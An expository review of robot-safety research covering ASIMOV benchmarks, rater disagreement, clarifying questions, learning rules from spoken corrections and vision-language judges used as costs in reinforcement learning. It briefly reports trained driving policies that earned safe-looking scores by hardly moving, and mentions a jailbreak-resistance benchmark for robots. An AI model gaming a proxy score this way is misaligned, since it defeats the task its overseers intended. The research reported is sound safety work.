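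Amending a rule doesn't always improve it. When Sermanet and colleagues amended Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, agreement fell from 75.1% to 67.7%. Even unamended, the laws did worse than generated rules. The drop may have occurred because each exception gives a model another basis for allowing an action, which matters more when the original rule is already broad. An amended rule needs testing on cases that the model that wrote it didn't account for.

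A constitution also leaves safety constraints only partly specified. "Do not place liquids too close to electronics" is a better rule than "no liquids", but the robot still needs a minimum distance.

### Later ASIMOV benchmarks

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark with three parts. The first has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in their mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and judge how a proposed action would affect it. The second has 287 generated videos, some of which lead up to an accident. In the third, the model gets an image and a rule about the robot's body, such as that it can't lift more than 20 kg, and has to point to the objects the robot may handle.

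The best models of September 2025 named the likely injury in about 92% of the written scenarios, but the top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. The models did worse on video. In the third part, they pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Rules about the gripper caused the most errors. One such rule was that a simple clamp can't lift objects that would rotate out of it because their weight is off-centre, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip. The rule contains no vague words, but applying it requires estimating how an object's weight is distributed from a picture of it.

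In another case, the model misinterpreted an ambiguous request. An image showed a climbing rope with one part glowing from friction. The rule prohibited touching anything hot from friction, and the request was to point to "the items that meet your constraints". The model correctly identified the hot part but then pointed to it, because it took the request to mean items that *broke* the rule. Jindal and colleagues trained the model on 200 examples to list every object and mark each one as allowed or not before answering. After training, the model avoided the mistake on this image, its overall violation rate fell below that of every other model in the comparison, and its reasoning became half as long.

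Google DeepMind has since extended the series. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for a reasoning model released at the same time, reports significant gains in following safety instructions but tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. The newest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether a model resists attempts to make a robot break its rules. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

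Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no verdicts don't show whether a model understands a hazard and can choose a safe response. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences.

### When people disagree about the label

All these scores compare a model with people, and people don't always agree. ASIMOV-2.0 therefore discards contested cases. It had five raters answer each question about the written scenarios and dropped scenarios with low consensus. It kept an image for the third part only if at least 80% of raters agreed that a forbidden object was present. The threshold for videos was 60%, which removes nothing on a yes-or-no question with five answers, because one side always has at least three votes.

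Discarding contested cases makes a benchmark more reliable, but it also removes the vague rules. Raters would probably disagree about a picture of a cup 15 cm from a laptop, for example, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle it.

Suppose ten people look at that picture and four of them call it a violation. Some may have missed that the cup is full, and a better picture would change their answer. Others may have seen everything and want a larger gap. In that case, adding raters would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't produce a correct answer, because the question "is this too close?" doesn't specify whose standard applies. The choice of label still has a large effect on training. Over 100 steps with the cup in this position, the majority label gives a total cost of 0, the average gives 40 and the strictest rater's label gives 100. With a budget of 25, the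 policy complies only under the majority label. The average of 0.4 is the share of raters who saw a violation, and doesn't measure how likely a spill is or how bad it would be.

Disagreement among people limits how high a judge can score. If people split 60–40 on 30% of questions and agree on the rest, a judge that always gives the majority answer will match a randomly chosen person on $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 88\%$ of questions. A score of 87.7% would then be close to the maximum, whereas it would mean about one error in eight if people agreed on everything.

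Even apparently clear cases produce some disagreement. Annotators in the study by Karne and Balaji applied the label "harmful" to 10% of the instructions that were written to be harmless. For a robot in a private home, the owner's standard is often the obvious one to use, at least when nobody else bears the risk, but finding it out requires asking the owner.

### Asking the person

The robot should ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. On the crowded table, placing the cup 34 cm away satisfies anyone who wants a gap of at least 5, 15 or 30 cm, so the robot doesn't need to know which. It needs to ask only if the person might want more than 34 cm. The person would probably find "I can put it 34 cm away, or should I move the books first?" easier to answer than "How far is away?"

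The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists three options: asking, looking from a better angle, or carrying out a small physical test. All three take time and can carry risks, so the survey recommends checking them for safety too. For example, tilting a closed bottle to feel whether it is full can cause a spill if the lid is loose. A robot that asks should move the cup away from the laptop before waiting for an answer.

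A model also has to recognize when to ask for clarification. GPT-4o asked instead of guessing in the tests in *From Words to Safety*, but the instructions were short and there were few possible constraints. In Scale AI's tests of software agents, leading models solved 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information. When some was missing and they could decide whether to ask for it, they solved at most 38% of database tasks and 12% of software engineering tasks. GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong assumptions, while Claude models often recognized that information was missing but didn't resolve the uncertainty. These errors are more serious for a robot, because a spill is harder to undo than an edit to a file.

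A simple approach is for the robot to query the model five times and ask the person unless all five answers agree. For the wet sponge, where the model's answers split 60–40, the robot would ask about 91% of the time. It would also ask about 10% of the time when the model gives the same answer 98% of the time. With 50 such decisions a day, it would ask about five needless questions, enough for many owners to switch the feature off. If the model is consistently wrong, all five answers agree and the robot never asks.

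## Learning constraints from spoken corrections

People often discover that they have a rule only when a robot is about to break it. Someone watching a robot arm carry a cup of water might say "a bit to the left", which applies only to the current movement, or "never go over the keyboard", which should still apply the next day, when the keyboard is somewhere else and the arm is doing another task. To learn such a rule, a system has to work out from one sentence what the rule covers and how long it lasts.

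### From a remark to a forbidden region

Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, did this for a wheeled robot. The robot starts with a failure set, the set of states it must never enter, which at first covers only the obstacles on its map. After a remark such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", the system takes four steps:

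1. An open-vocabulary detector, a vision-language model that finds objects from a description, receives the camera image and everything the person has said so far. It draws boxes around the matching parts of the image.
2. The software uses depth readings to project the boxes onto the floor. It ignores distant pixels, which could mark free floor as forbidden.
3. The projected region $B_t$ joins the failure set, so $F_{t+1} = F_t \cup B_t$.
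4. Reachability analysis recomputes which states lead into the failure set whatever the robot does.

For the last step, let $g(s)$ be a margin that is positive outside the failure set, such as the distance to it. The analysis computes, roughly,

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{\text{disturbances}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; g(s_t)$$

The value $V(s)$ is the smallest future margin the robot can guarantee if it steers as well as possible under worst-case disturbances, such as wheel slip. If $V(s) \le 0$, the robot can't be sure of staying out of the forbidden region. A safety filter uses the planner's action while $V$ is above a small threshold, and otherwise takes the action that raises $V$ fastest. The filter in *From Words to Safety* estimates a similar score for a sample of motions, whereas reachability analysis computes $V$ for every state.

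The state includes the robot's heading. The simulated robot can't drive slower than 0.1 m/s or turn faster than 1 radian per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 10 cm. Even without disturbances, a robot 6 cm from the long edge of a rug will end up on the rug if it is facing the edge, but it can stay off the rug if it is driving parallel to the edge.

To save time, the software starts each update from the previous $V$, since a new region mostly changes the values near that region. One update in a simulated home gym still took 3 seconds. The robot uses the old filter during that time, and at its top speed of 1 m/s it could travel 3 m.

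Santos and colleagues compared planners and filters with and without the spoken rule. The robot had to avoid a workout area in a home gym and an expensive rug in a hallway. A real robot had to avoid a taped-off area.

| Method | Home gym | Hallway | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, map only | Broke the rule | Broke the rule | Broke the rule |
| Planner and filter, map only | Broke the rule | Broke the rule | Not tested |
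| Planner with the spoken rule | Collided | Broke the rule | Collided |
| Planner and filter with the spoken rule | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |

Obeying spoken corrections slowed the real robot, which took 26.2 seconds to reach the goal instead of 17.6. In the hallway, the filter overrode the planner 62% of the time. The results include only one outcome per method and scene, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

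When the person spoke late, 12 seconds into the gym run, the robot couldn't avoid the area completely, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible. The size of the forbidden region also depended on the wording. It was 0.83 times the size of the true region for "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times the size for "exercise station", covering most of the room.

This method is hard to apply to an arm because the computation grows with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable needs a million entries for the wheeled robot's position and heading, and $10^{14}$ for the angles of a seven-joint arm. For a simulated arm, Tabbara and colleagues avoided such a grid by training a reachability filter that takes the rule as an input.

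### Correcting a motion or stating a rule

Earlier systems differed in which kind of remark they could use. The system in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) handled both lasting constraints and temporary directions. A network turned the sentence and an image into a cost map and a mask showing where the map applied. For "stay away from the bottle", the mask covered the whole workspace and the software kept the cost. For "go to the left of the bottle", the mask covered only a path, and the software dropped the cost once the arm arrived.

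The stay-away constraints worked in 95% of tests, compared with 45% for "left of" instructions. When two identical objects were in view, the network drew paths to both. The stay-away constraints last only until the task ends, because the published algorithm starts each task with an empty list, although Sharma and colleagues describe them as permanent.

*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti et al., 2023) supported only motion corrections. The user steered a robot arm with a joystick, and a remark such as "tilt down a little bit" changed what the joystick did. Corrections went onto a stack, and the user pressed a button to remove the latest one. The model processed each remark separately, so it couldn't interpret "undo that". "Rotate" was ambiguous because some users meant it from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's.

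*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to sort users' corrections into changes to the plan, such as "You should open the drawer first", and changes to the motion, such as "move a little bit to the right". The system saved reusable information from both kinds, including general limits ("the robot can only grasp one thing at a time") and numbers such as a grasp position. In new tasks that depended on a user's preferences, people made 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 when the system only reused old plans. Each scenario had only three trials.

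A correction can also persist in a neural network's weights. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets a spoken command override the robot's own choice of next step, and later uses the commands as training data. Success on long tasks such as packing a bag rose from 15% to 50% with live corrections, and from 15% to 45% after retraining. Storing corrections this way suits skills better than prohibitions, because nobody can look up, check or delete a rule in the weights. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) instead stores each correction as a short written rule or code pattern, and gives a language model the whole collection whenever the model writes a new policy.

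### What "not so close!" means

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of water 12 cm from both a laptop and its owner's hand, and the owner says "not so close!" The owner could mean "keep water away from the laptop" or "keep away from my hand". *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a system that learns from yes-or-no feedback, uses a similar case with a glass of water to illustrate that one correction can't distinguish between two rules that both explain it.

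A second event can distinguish between the two rules. Suppose both rules start out equally likely, and the owner objects 80% of the time when the arm breaks the intended rule and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Later, the arm carries water past the owner's hand while the laptop is in another room.

| Event | Chance under the laptop rule | Chance under the hand rule | Probability of the laptop rule afterwards |
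|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, owner objects | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Second pass, owner objects | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Second pass, owner says nothing | 95% | 20% | 83% |

The last two rows are alternatives that each start from the 50% in the first row. Silence is weaker evidence than an objection because people don't always speak up. A more specific second remark, such as "mind the keyboard", would settle the question.

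The distance is also uncertain. The objection at 12 cm suggests the limit is higher. If the owner later watches water pass the laptop at 30 cm and says nothing, the limit is probably between the two. Testing distances in that range would mean carrying water closer to the laptop to see whether the owner objects, so it is better to ask the owner.

The robot can't tell from the first pass whether the rule is temporary or permanent. The owner might be worried about an important call that afternoon, or might never want water near the laptop. Keeping a temporary rule too long leads to some unnecessary detours, while dropping a permanent one could ruin the laptop. Without other evidence, the robot should therefore keep the rule and check with the owner later.

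### Broadening a rule too far

If the system learns "keep the cup away from this laptop", it may carry the cup over a phone the next day. Learning "keep the cup away from everything on the desk" would leave it unable to deliver the cup. *CRAFT* handles this by keeping specific memories alongside general rules. If the owner has already judged an action in a nearly identical situation, the system follows that judgment. Otherwise it combines predictions from memory, a set of possible rules and a learned model, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted past feedback.

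*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses GPT-4o to edit the list of features that a robot's reward depends on. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can make three edits:

- Add the distance to the laptop.
- Generalise "laptop" to "electronics".
- Remove a feature that no longer matters, such as the distance to a bowl.

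Demonstrations then set the weight of each feature. In a simulated scenario that needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (worst behaviour) to 1 (best), while a method that could only add features scored 0.69.

In separate tests, adding a rule went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising one in 5.7% and removing one in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, all three edits would be right about 83% of the time. Wrong removals are the most worrying errors for safety because they can delete a rule that nobody withdrew.

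How a correction generalises depends on which property the system picks. FLEX's example scene labels both the laptop and a phone as "metal" and "electronic". A rule about metal objects would fit the remark as well as one about electronics, but it would also keep coffee away from a steel sink. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to choose the property, which works for widely shared preferences and fails for unusual personal ones. FLEX also ignores the request for more distance in "stay *even further* away from the laptop", because it uses remarks only to identify features, not to set their weights.

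Some rules suit certain tasks but are too broad for others. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) gives the example of a language model turning "you hit the table while you were moving" into "ensure the robot stays a safe height above the table". This rule is sensible when the arm is carrying something, but a robot that followed it strictly could never wipe the table.

### Stores of learned rules

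*A Generalizable Approach for Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planner with Constraint Space*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, describes SafeCS, a planning system that stores its rules as sentences, such as "keep electronics away from water". SafeCS generates new rules itself instead of taking them from a person's remarks, but a store of spoken rules would have many of the same problems.

SafeCS retrieves the rules that seem relevant to a task, and a language model scores how well they cover it. If the score is below 0.6, the model writes a new rule and a planner makes a plan under it. An inspector, also a language model, checks the plan for hazards. If it finds one, the system rewrites the rule and tries again, up to three times. The system stores rules that pass. In one demonstration, a real robot told to water a plant first moved a power strip out of the way.

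The inspector checks a rule only through the plan for the current task, so a rule that is too broad for other tasks can still pass. Wu and colleagues tested versions of the system on 100 simulated tasks.

| Version | Safe | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (Safety-as-Policy) | 36% | 27% |
| Stored rules only | 47% | 46% |
| New rules only | 82% | 71% |
| Stored and new rules | 83% | 79% |

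Most of the safety gain came from writing a rule for each task, and the initial store of rules added only one percentage point. If the robot asked for human help before anything went wrong, the run counted as both safe and successful, so these figures overstate what it could do alone. After two rounds of adding generated rules to the store, the version that used only stored rules was safe in 62% of tasks, up from 47%. The new rules apparently came from the same 100 tasks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

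Finding the right rules later is harder than saving them. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, which describes a later version of the system, tested this with 93 stored rules and 150 new combinations of task and scene. The trained selector found 37.5% of the rules that applied, and only 40.2% of the rules it chose were relevant. It chose exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases. Choosing rules by similarity of wording did worse, finding only 24.3% of those that applied. The inspector is therefore essential, and the best of three versions correctly passed or failed 97.7% of plans. A second model also reviews the inspector's corrections before the system stores new rules.

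### When corrections contradict each other

A spoken correction can conflict with what the robot observes. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), on agents in text-based worlds, treats a user's factual correction as a hypothesis until observations confirm or contradict it. If someone wrongly says that a cup is full, the robot carries it with unnecessary care, but if they wrongly say that it's empty, the robot may tip water onto a laptop. A robot can therefore act on a new prohibition at once, but should check a claim that would relax an existing one.

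Two people's requirements can also conflict, as when one wants the cup at least 20 cm from the laptop and the other wants it within 15 cm, where they can reach it. If the second person instead wanted it at least 40 cm away, a 40 cm gap would satisfy both. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) similarly defines a conflict as an option that one user prefers and another dislikes, and resolves it by formally weighing the users' arguments. That seems reasonable for choosing music, but for safety it could let one person's convenience outweigh the risk to another person's laptop.

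*COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, handles commands that someone else gives the robot in the middle of a task. It uses GPT-4o to predict how the user would want to resolve the situation, based on earlier cases and how urgent it is. The simpler policy of obeying the latest speaker would let a guest cancel the owner's rule without knowing it existed. A safer policy is to let anyone add a restriction but let only the owner or the person who added it remove it. A child could still ban the robot from the kitchen, so the owner needs to be able to see the list of restrictions.

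### When a rule should expire

Santos and colleagues give examples of rules that need to last for very different lengths of time. A rule about a workout area can end when the exercise ends, and a rule about a coffee spill can end when the floor is clean. A rule about an expensive rug should last until the owner withdraws it. A fixed limit of one day would drop the rug rule too early and keep the workout area blocked for hours after everyone had left.

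Their system adds regions to the failure set but has no step for removing them. The detector also receives everything the person has said, so "you can drive on the rug again" would probably make it detect the rug again. SafeCS also only adds to its store.

To end a rule when its cause disappears, the robot must notice that the cause has gone. If a detector misses a spill in 20% of images, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.03% only if the misses are independent. Glare that hides the spill in one image will probably hide it in the next four, so looking from another angle gives better evidence than taking more pictures from the same place.

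To end a rule at the right time, a system also needs information that many systems don't record. The constraint template in *From Words to Safety* has fields for the object and the distance, but none for who set the rule or when it ends. Without the original remark, the software can't determine which rule "forget what I just said" refers to. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses earlier remarks to interpret such requests. Its system asks an open question when a remark is unclear and confirms each change in one sentence, such as "I'm decreasing the pressure by half." For a lasting rule, the confirmation could be "I'll keep drinks 20 cm from the laptop from now on", so the owner can correct the object, the distance or the duration before the robot relies on the rule.

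## Vision-language models as cost judges inside the training loop

A VLM judge can supply the cost for a rule such as "keep drinks 20 cm from the laptop" using only a camera image and the text of the rule, without a 3D map or generated code. But training may need hundreds of thousands of answers from the judge, and each one must be converted to a number.

### The loop

With a judge in the loop, training in a simulator goes like this:

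1. The policy receives an observation and chooses an action.
2. The simulator carries out the action and renders an image of the result.
3. Every few steps, the judge receives the image and the rule.
4. Software turns the judge's answer into a cost. Between queries, it reuses the last one.
5. It stores the cost with the observation, action and reward.
6. After enough steps, the training algorithm updates the multiplier and the policy.

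Tetteh and Fleming queried CLIP this way in their driving experiments, but used its scores to adjust the reward and the multiplier and left the simulator's own cost unchanged. In most runs they queried it every fourth step, and they updated the policy every 20,000 steps, which makes 5,000 queries per update. Their software encoded the sentences once at the start, so each query only had to process a new image.

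Reusing a score for four steps makes the cost noisier without biasing it. If a gripper touches the blade for two steps, the query has a 50% chance of catching the contact. A caught contact counts as four steps and a missed one as zero, so the average is still two. The total for a single episode can be far from the true cost.

Before the first query of an episode, there is no danger score to reuse, so the software fills in 0. No image in 180 test episodes scored below 0.594, so 0 rates these steps as far safer than any scene in those episodes. This hardly matters for three steps in an episode of 1,000, but it would matter a lot if the judge often failed to answer.

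The policy and the judge can receive different inputs. Tetteh and Fleming's policy received only a list of numbers describing the car and its surroundings, not the image. This works as long as those numbers include whatever the rule is about. If a robot arm's policy has no information about where a laptop is, penalties for holding a cup over it will look random, and the policy may learn to avoid carrying cups at all.

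### Similarity judges

A similarity judge such as CLIP uses cosine similarity to compare the image with a "safe" sentence and an "unsafe" one. Here are invented values for "a cup standing beside a laptop" and "a cup held above a laptop".

| Image | Similarity to "beside" | Similarity to "above" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup beside the laptop | 0.262 | 0.241 | 0.021 |
| Cup above the laptop | 0.257 | 0.246 | 0.011 |
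| Cup beside the laptop, lights dimmed | 0.249 | 0.239 | 0.010 |

The "safe" sentence is the better match all three times, so a judge that picks the better match flags nothing. A threshold of 0.015 catches the violation but also flags the dim room. Multiplying the differences by 100 before converting them to probabilities gives 89%, 75% and 73% for "safe", which looks more decisive but adds no information.

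Tetteh and Fleming measured real differences about this small on 2,400 frames from 12 driving videos. The safe sentences scored higher on every frame, and the median difference in each video was between 0.011 and 0.046. On one racetrack, the median was 0.0115 while the car was touching something and 0.0225 otherwise. On a harder version of the track, the medians were 0.0144 and 0.0195. A cost built on such scores depends on changes in the second or third decimal place, and lighting and camera angle also cause changes of that size.

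Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, used a similarity judge to train a car in the driving simulator CARLA. Their safe sentence was "the road is clear with no car accidents" and their unsafe one "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The score was half the difference:

$$R = 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{clear}) - 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{collision})$$

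The software clipped $R$ to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. This range suggests that ordinary images matched the collision sentence slightly better than the clear one, the opposite of what Tetteh and Fleming found with their sentences. The sign of the difference therefore means little by itself, and a designer has to look at the scores of typical images before choosing a threshold.

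The stretched score then set the target speed as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose the similarities are 0.230 and 0.240, so that $R = -0.005$ and the score is 0.83. If the car ahead comes closer and the similarities change to 0.215 and 0.255, $R$ falls to −0.02 and the score to 0.33. With a maximum of 30 km/h, the target speed drops from 25 to 10 km/h. The reward was highest when the car drove at the target speed, and the software multiplied it by three sensor-based terms for the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading, and how steadily it kept its position. Because this is a reward rather than a cost with a budget, the training sets no limit on collisions.

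After a million training steps, the team tested the car on ten routes and compared it with other ways of using CLIP.

| Reward | Average speed | Routes finished |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, plus sensor terms | 19.3 km/h | 93% |
| Safe sentence only, plus sensor terms | 19.4 km/h | 75% |
| Unsafe sentence only, plus sensor terms | 19.2 km/h | 77% |
| Earlier method with an unsafe sentence and a speed reward | 18.9 km/h | 67% |
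| Four earlier methods with CLIP scores alone | 0.2–0.5 km/h | 0% |

The four cars in the last row had few collisions because they hardly moved. A parked car looks safe in every frame, so a judge that only scores danger gives the policy no reason to drive. Anyone training on a judge's score needs a separate reward for the task and should report progress next to violations. The comparison also has no row that keeps the sensor terms and drops CLIP, so it's unclear how much of the 93% is due to the sentences.

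A similarity judge also doesn't detect dangers that its sentences don't mention. When the car left the road, its images became less similar to *both* sentences, and the score stayed almost flat. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wording, which described collisions but not road edges. A household rule about liquids would presumably need sentences about tilting, dripping and spilling.

A larger model gave a clearer signal in one side collision. The smallest CLIP model's score stayed near −0.02 throughout, while the score of the largest, which has over a billion parameters, fell to −0.14. But the limit of −0.03 discards most of that fall, so a near miss and a crash could get the same score. The trained policies didn't improve steadily with model size. The car trained with the second-largest model had the fewest collisions but drove at about 2 km/h.

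### Generative judges

A generative judge produces its judgment as text. Its prompt can include a longer rule and facts that the image doesn't show, and its output can include reasons. The software then has to extract a label or a number from the output and handle outputs that contain neither. If it records an unreadable output as "no violation", judge failures look the same as safe behavior in the training data. It is safer to record the judgment as missing and leave that step out of the cost average, as long as somebody monitors how often this happens.

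Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, had Qwen-VL-8B, a generative VLM, judge frames from recorded drives in CARLA. The prompt contained the front camera image and the car's speed. It told the model to check first whether something blocked the view, then to list the objects in the scene, and then to give a safety score from 0 to 1. It also listed reference points:

| Score | Example in the prompt |
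|---|---|
| 1.0 | Empty road |
| 0.7 | Ordinary city traffic |
| 0.4 | Yellow light, or the car ahead braking hard |
| 0.3 | Red light, or a car less than 10 m ahead |
| 0.2 | Cyclist or pedestrian in the lane |
| 0.0–0.1 | Crash imminent, or view blocked |

The model returned its reasons and the score in a fixed format, and the software kept only the score for training. The reasons are still useful for checking the score. In one example that the team counts as accurate, the model first gave 0.4 for a red light with a car ahead, then lowered the score to 0.35. Its stated reason was that the low speed made the risk slightly smaller. Lower scores mean more danger on this scale, so the score should have gone up.

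The scores generally fell as the simulator's measure of danger rose, but they could stay high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues think this is probably because the model is weak at recognising accidents and because the recordings came from skilled drivers, whose few collisions were often rear-end hits by other cars, which the front camera can't show. They capped the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's danger measure exceeded 0.9. Even with the cap, a crash can count as no worse than a yellow light and better than a red one by the prompt's reference points. The cap also needs a danger measure from outside the VLM, which a household robot may not have.

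The safety score isn't the cost here. The cost in the constraint comes from the simulator and combines collisions, time to collision, distance to other vehicles and lane departures. The VLM's score $\alpha$ controls how strongly the policy learns from reward in a given situation. It multiplies the usual weight by

$$\epsilon + (1 - \epsilon)\,\alpha$$

where $\epsilon$ keeps the weight above zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an invented value, the factor is 0.91 for a score of 0.9 and 0.28 for a score of 0.2, so the policy learns about a third as much from a reward in the dangerous scene. The factor is the same for every action in that scene. It can't tell the policy to brake instead of accelerating, and that information has to come from the cost.

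The next table compares the system with an otherwise similar one that had the constraint but no VLM score.

| Task | Cost without VLM | Cost with VLM | Driving score without VLM | Driving score with VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 21.6 | 18.8 | 283 | 272 |
| Merging | 2.6 | 2.5 | 79 | 147 |
| Left turns | 3.8 | 1.8 | 215 | 232 |
| Navigation | 46.4 | 42.1 | 603 | 492 |
| Right turns | 3.7 | 2.8 | 61 | 113 |
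| Roundabout | 4.1 | 3.7 | 104 | 110 |

The cost fell in all six tasks, but some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The cost also stayed far above the training limit of 10 on the four-lane road and in navigation. The cars finished 52% of their routes in the left-turn task and 26% or less in each of the others, including 1% in navigation. The VLM score probably made driving somewhat safer here, but none of these policies was good at its task.

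Both studies concern driving and use one fixed description of safety, so neither tests whether a judge can switch to a new rule. Being able to switch is the main appeal of stating rules in words. Huang and colleagues argue that VLM scores suit robot arms better than cars, because a goal like "Put carrot in bowl" is clearer than "drive safely". That seems right for goals, but while one image at the end can show that the carrot is in the bowl, a safety rule has to hold in every image along the way, including those in which the gripper hides the object the rule concerns.

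### One frame, two frames or a clip

The form of the question determines which violations a judge can detect at all.

| Form | Example | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | "Is the cup above the laptop?" | Visible positions and contacts | Speed, order of events |
| Two frames | "Which of these is more dangerous?" | Small differences in degree | Whether either one breaks the rule |
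| Short clip | "Did the arm slow down near the vase?" | Speed and order within the clip | Anything before the clip |

Text in the prompt can supply some of the information an image lacks. Qu and colleagues included the car's speed because a single frame doesn't show it. Software could similarly add to the judge's prompt that the gripper touched water a minute ago.

Comparing two frames avoids asking for a number, which VLMs may give inconsistently. To turn the comparisons into costs, one can use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices. It gives each frame a cost $c$ and assumes that the judge calls frame B more dangerous than frame A with probability

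$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_B - c_A)}}$$

Suppose frame A shows the cup beside the laptop, B shows it at the edge and C shows it above the keyboard. If the judge picks B over A 73% of the time, the costs of A and B differ by 1. If it picks C over B 88% of the time, the costs of B and C differ by 2. The costs of A and C therefore differ by 3, so the model predicts that the judge will pick C over A 95% of the time, which a few direct comparisons can test. In practice, a network predicts the cost from the image, and training adjusts it until the predicted choices match the judge's. The network can then score frames that the judge never compared.

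The comparisons determine only differences between costs, but a constraint needs absolute values. Costs of 0, 1 and 3 fit these answers as well as 5, 6 and 8. In episodes of fixed length, adding 5 to every step doesn't change how policies rank by total reward or cost. But over 200 steps it adds 1,000 to the total, so no policy could keep to a budget of 25. Someone has to set the zero point, for instance by assigning a cost of 0 to a few clearly harmless frames, and then choose a budget on that scale. The fit also needs a penalty on large costs, because if the judge picks C every time, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

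A clip can show that the arm rushed past the vase, but the judge then gives one verdict for many steps. At 20 steps per second, a two-second clip contains 40 steps, and penalising them all equally also penalises the careful ones. Overlapping clips help locate the violation. If the judge passes steps 1–40 and flags steps 11–50, the violation probably happened, or at least finished, in steps 41–50. RoboCLIP, one of the four CLIP-only methods in the comparison above, originally gave a single reward at the end of each episode, based on a video of the whole episode. Huang and colleagues changed it to score every frame because they considered driving too complex for one score per episode.

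### The number of queries

A training run of a million steps that queries the judge every fourth step needs 250,000 calls. How long those calls take depends almost entirely on the judge. Tetteh and Fleming measured the CLIP time below on a data-centre GPU, and the other two times are assumptions.

| Judge | Time per call | 250,000 calls, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.1 ms | 30 minutes |
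| Small generative model | 0.5 s | 35 hours |
| Large generative model | 3 s | 9 days |

At a tenth of a cent per call, a run would cost $250. Comparing two methods with ten runs each would take five million calls and cost $5,000.

Rendering images for a vision-language judge can take longer than running the judge. In one simulated task, training normally needed no images and took 1.7 hours. Adding CLIP raised this to 7.7 hours, an increase of about 86 ms per query. CLIP itself accounts for roughly a tenth of that increase, and rendering probably accounts for most of the rest. On another set of driving tasks, training time rose by only 24–34%.

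The simulator doesn't have to wait while the judge scores each image. Huang and colleagues stored the images in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps that the training algorithm draws on repeatedly. Their software periodically scored a batch of images and wrote the rewards back into the buffer. An algorithm that updates after every 20,000 steps can likewise send all 5,000 images at once, as long as the scores arrive before the update. Running 50 calls in parallel cuts the small generative model's time from 35 hours to about 42 minutes.

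Qu and colleagues went further and queried the VLM only about the recorded drives, before policy training began. A learned world model then predicted the safety score along with its other outputs, so the 500,000 training steps needed no VLM calls. The number of calls depends on the size of the recording, not the length of training. However, the VLM never evaluates the situations the new policy gets into, and a recording of skilled drivers contains few dangerous situations.

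Simple checks can also reduce the number of queries, for example by skipping questions about spilled water while the gripper is empty. If the gripper is empty in 80% of steps, 50,000 queries are enough.

### Late verdicts

A slow judge can cause training to penalise the wrong action. Suppose an arm takes 20 steps per second and holds a cup over a laptop from step 100 to step 106. The judge needs half a second, so its verdict on the image from step 100 arrives at step 110, when the arm is already moving away. If the software stores the cost with the current step, training penalises the arm for moving away. The software therefore needs to label each image with its step number and store the cost with that step. This solves the problem during training, because the policy update can wait until the missing verdicts arrive.

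A robot at work can't undo a movement it has already made. If it queries the judge once a second and each answer takes half a second, the verdict in use is based on an image taken 0.5 to 1.5 seconds earlier. At 20 cm/s the arm moves up to 30 cm in that time, and a person can reach into its path. The robot could always assume that a hand is present, which is safe but may leave no route through a narrow workspace. If it trusts the latest verdict instead, those routes stay open, but it misses a hand that arrived after the image was taken.

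A safety filter can take a middle course by letting its stopping distance depend on the age of the verdict. Let $p$ be the filter's estimate that the object in the way is a hand. After a verdict it starts at $p_0$ and then drifts towards a cautious value $q$:

$$p(t) = q + (p_0 - q)\,e^{-kt}$$

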